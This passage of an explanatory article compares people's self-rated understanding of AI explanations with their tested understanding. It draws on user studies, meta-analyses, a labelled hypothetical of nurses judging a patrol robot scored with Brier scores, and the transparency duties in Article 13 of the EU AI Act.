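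For one group, the heatmap highlighted exactly the right stretch. For the others, the researchers shifted the highlighted region so that it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's label for 20 more without it. They were right 69% of the time with fully correct heatmaps, and 62%, 54% and 52% of the time when correctness was 85%, 70% and 55%. Guessing would give 50%. The difference between 69% and 62% could be due to chance.

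Afterwards, participants rated five statements about the explanations. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works, compared with 40% at the 70% level and 37% at the 55% level. Ratings and scores therefore moved in the same direction, and someone using this rating to choose between a correct heatmap and a badly misplaced one would have picked the correct one.

But the rating was much less sensitive than the test. The drop from the 100% group to the 70% group was about 3.8 standard errors on the test and, by a rough calculation, 1.9 on the rating. A researcher who used only the percentage agreeing would need about four times as many participants to be equally sure of the drop. Using the full 5-point answers might narrow this gap. The ratings were also misleadingly high, since over a third of people in the 55% group said they understood an AI that they could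 predict barely better than chance.

In the group with fully correct heatmaps, correlations between ratings and scores ranged from .28 to .43. In the other groups, most were near zero. Baer and colleagues conclude that ratings tracked understanding only when explanations were fully correct. In the two lowest groups, though, luck over 20 questions would account for roughly three quarters of the variation in scores, so no rating could have tracked scores closely. The 85% group is better evidence for their conclusion, because luck accounts for only a little over a third of the variation and most correlations were still near zero. With about 50 people in each group, even the contrast between the 85% and 100% groups is tentative.

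Here the ratings put the designs in roughly the right order but mostly did not rank their users correctly, the reverse of the phone-interface example. The experiment degraded one kind of explanation in one way, so the result may not hold for designs that differ in tone, length or difficulty.

A more informative design may lower ratings. *Better Together?* (2024) cites a study in which detailed explanations of a system's inner workings raised people's tested understanding but lowered their self-reported understanding. In an engineer's comparison of two designs, that result would mean a negative $\Delta R$ and a positive $\Delta T$. Most participants in *Better Together?* itself reported no change in their understanding after exploring explanations, yet in interviews they described how it had improved. They seem to have judged themselves by a higher standard after learning how much there was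 to know.

### What the reviews have pooled

No review seems to have counted how often ratings and tests agree in studies that compare designs by both, which would be the most useful evidence, or pooled the correlations between the two among users. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a moderate correlation between explainability and trust. But 60 of the studies measured trust by questionnaire and the rest by methods such as interviews and observation, so the result is little evidence about test scores. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, notes that self-reported and tested understanding don't always align, and gives people's "illusory confidence" as one reason.

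In individual studies, correlations between ratings and performance mostly range from about zero to .4 in absolute value, as they did in the pension study by Shymanski and colleagues. Nearly all of these correlations were calculated across users rather than across designs.

Haag's meta-analysis pools measures of performance, but not ratings, from 33 studies in which people classified things themselves. It excludes studies in which people predicted a model's output. People who had an AI's predictions with explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (4,589 participants). Much of that gain comes from the predictions. Adding explanations to the predictions improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). This gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant when Haag excluded studies with a high risk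 of bias.

So even if an explanation clearly raises a rating, the evidence, on average, gives no reason to expect a comparable improvement in decisions. For example, Silva and colleagues' lay participants rated counterfactual explanations highest, but the pooled effect of such explanations on performance was −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21). That interval is wide, and the ratings and performance data come from different studies, so counterfactuals may still help in some tasks.

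*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review of 51 studies, covers both kinds of outcome. The table counts only studies that explicitly measured an outcome.

| Outcome | Studies | Reported a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability, mostly by rating | 33 | 76% |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 73% |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 68% |
| Protection against following wrong advice | 6 | 33% |

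By these counts, explanations improve decisions almost as often as they improve ratings. The figure for decisions is probably too high, because some studies compared doctors who had an AI that explained its predictions with doctors who had no AI. The reviewers cite as a positive result that the neurosurgeons read brain scans better with explanations, although they improved almost as much with the AI's predictions alone.

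The gap between ratings and tests is clearer in the eight studies that the reviewers judged to have a low risk of bias. In one, 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for understandability and trust. In another, 45 emergency doctors used heatmaps while interpreting chest X-rays on the job and did not change their diagnoses. The contrast is only suggestive because the doctors and systems differed. A study of 27 ophthalmologists compared ratings and tests directly and found that the doctors often overestimated their own comprehension.

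Ratings can sometimes show a problem that a test would find. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, adding detail to the explanations made diagnoses less accurate, and the clinicians also rated the explanations harder to understand. Their trust did not change, so a designer who asked only about trust would have missed the problem.

### What ratings are good for

Researchers can collect ratings without knowing the right answers, which is a large advantage when nobody can fully describe how an agent works or nobody has yet written a test for a new robot. Ratings are also cheap. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with realistic tasks are expensive and could slow the development of new systems.

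The extra cost of testing can be exaggerated, though. Baer and colleagues paid 200 participants £3 each, about £600 in total, and half of them finished within about 12 minutes. Preparing an AI whose reasons were known in advance was probably most of the work.

Some questions also depend on people's opinions. A hospital may want to know whether passengers feel safe in its shuttle, whether the robot's messages irritate nurses, and whether nurses will keep the robot switched on. Testing how well people predict the robot's behavior can't answer these questions. Ratings can't fully answer the last one either, but if nurses say they find the robot baffling, the hospital has reason to worry that they'll switch it off, even if they score well on a test.

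A mistaken rating is also useful. Two nurses may both wrongly think that the robot will report every fall, but one would check anyway while the other is certain. The hospital can tell them apart only by asking for a rating alongside the test.

### A confidence rating for every answer

A practical way to compare users' perceived and measured understanding is to ask them for a prediction and then how likely it is to be right. The hospital study and the Ms. Pacman study both collected confidence for each answer, but on scales of agreement or in words. A percentage is better because researchers can compare it directly with the percentage of correct answers.

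In an invented example, 20 nurses each try two screens for a patrol robot. With each screen, a nurse reads ten situations, predicts whether the robot will raise an alarm, and chooses 60%, 80% or 95% as the chance that she is right. This gives 200 answers per screen.

| Stated chance of being right | Screen A: answers | Screen A: correct | Screen B: answers | Screen B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
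| 60% | 50 | 28 (56%) | 100 | 62 (62%) |
| 80% | 50 | 31 (62%) | 60 | 47 (78%) |
| 95% | 100 | 68 (68%) | 40 | 38 (95%) |
| All answers | 200 | 127 (63.5%) | 200 | 147 (73.5%) |

The average confidence is (50 × 60 + 50 × 80 + 100 × 95) / 200 = 82.5% with screen A and 73% with screen B. A rating alone would favour A, but A's users are right 10 percentage points less often than B's users and are overconfident by 19 points. B's users are well *calibrated*, meaning they are right about as often as they expect to be.

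The researcher can combine accuracy and calibration in one number, the Brier score. If a nurse gives a probability $c$ of being right, and $x$ is 1 when she is right and 0 when she is wrong, her score for that answer is $(c - x)^2$. Lower scores are better. A correct answer given with 95% confidence scores .0025, and a wrong one scores .9025. The average is .27 for screen A and .18 for screen B. Someone who said 50% every time would score .25, so A's users would have scored better by doing that, even though they were right more often than chance.

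The score also gives people a reason to be honest. If a nurse's real chance of being right is $p$ and she states $c$, her expected score is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$$

which is lowest when $c = p$. If researchers pay a bonus that falls in proportion to the score, she can't expect to gain by exaggerating her confidence or by hiding it.

The number of confident mistakes may matter most to a ward. Nurses gave 32 wrong answers at 95% confidence with screen A and two with screen B. The designer could learn what to fix from those answers, for example if most involved a fall behind a closed door.

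Ten answers are too few to judge whether one nurse is calibrated, and the unit of analysis should be the nurse rather than the answer. The questions also need to include situations where a plausible but wrong rule gives the wrong prediction. A hospital would still need to check how nurses respond to real alarms.

### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

The choice between ratings and tests could have legal consequences in the European Union. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk AI systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are organisations or people who use a system in their work, such as an employer that uses software to rank job applicants. Providers must also supply clear and comprehensible instructions covering matters such as the system's accuracy and known limits.

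These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that an amendment had moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law already covers.

Article 13 doesn't prescribe a rating or a test, but its wording is about what deployers are able to do, and a test is better evidence of that. Recruiters who give the ranking software 6 out of 7 for clarity might still misread a score of 72 as a 72% chance that an applicant will do well in the job. The medical-imaging review makes a similar point about rules that require explainability. It argues that the evidence doesn't support the assumption that any explanation improves safety, and that studies of clinicians' perceptions are not enough to establish clinical benefit.

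A prediction test may not be the right one either. A recruiter needs to know what the software's score for an applicant means and when to disregard it, but doesn't need to guess the score. In a suitable test, recruiters would see real outputs, some of them wrong, and say what each one means and what they would do next. The provider could report separately how often recruiters followed good recommendations and how often they rejected bad ones.

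Even a good test wouldn't settle whether a provider has complied with Article 13, because the Act sets no pass mark and a provider that writes its own questions can make them easy. The article also regulates how the provider designs the system, so a low score from recruiters who never opened the instructions wouldn't prove a breach. Ratings could help the provider find out which instructions people struggle with, but ratings alone would give it no evidence that recruiters interpret the output correctly.
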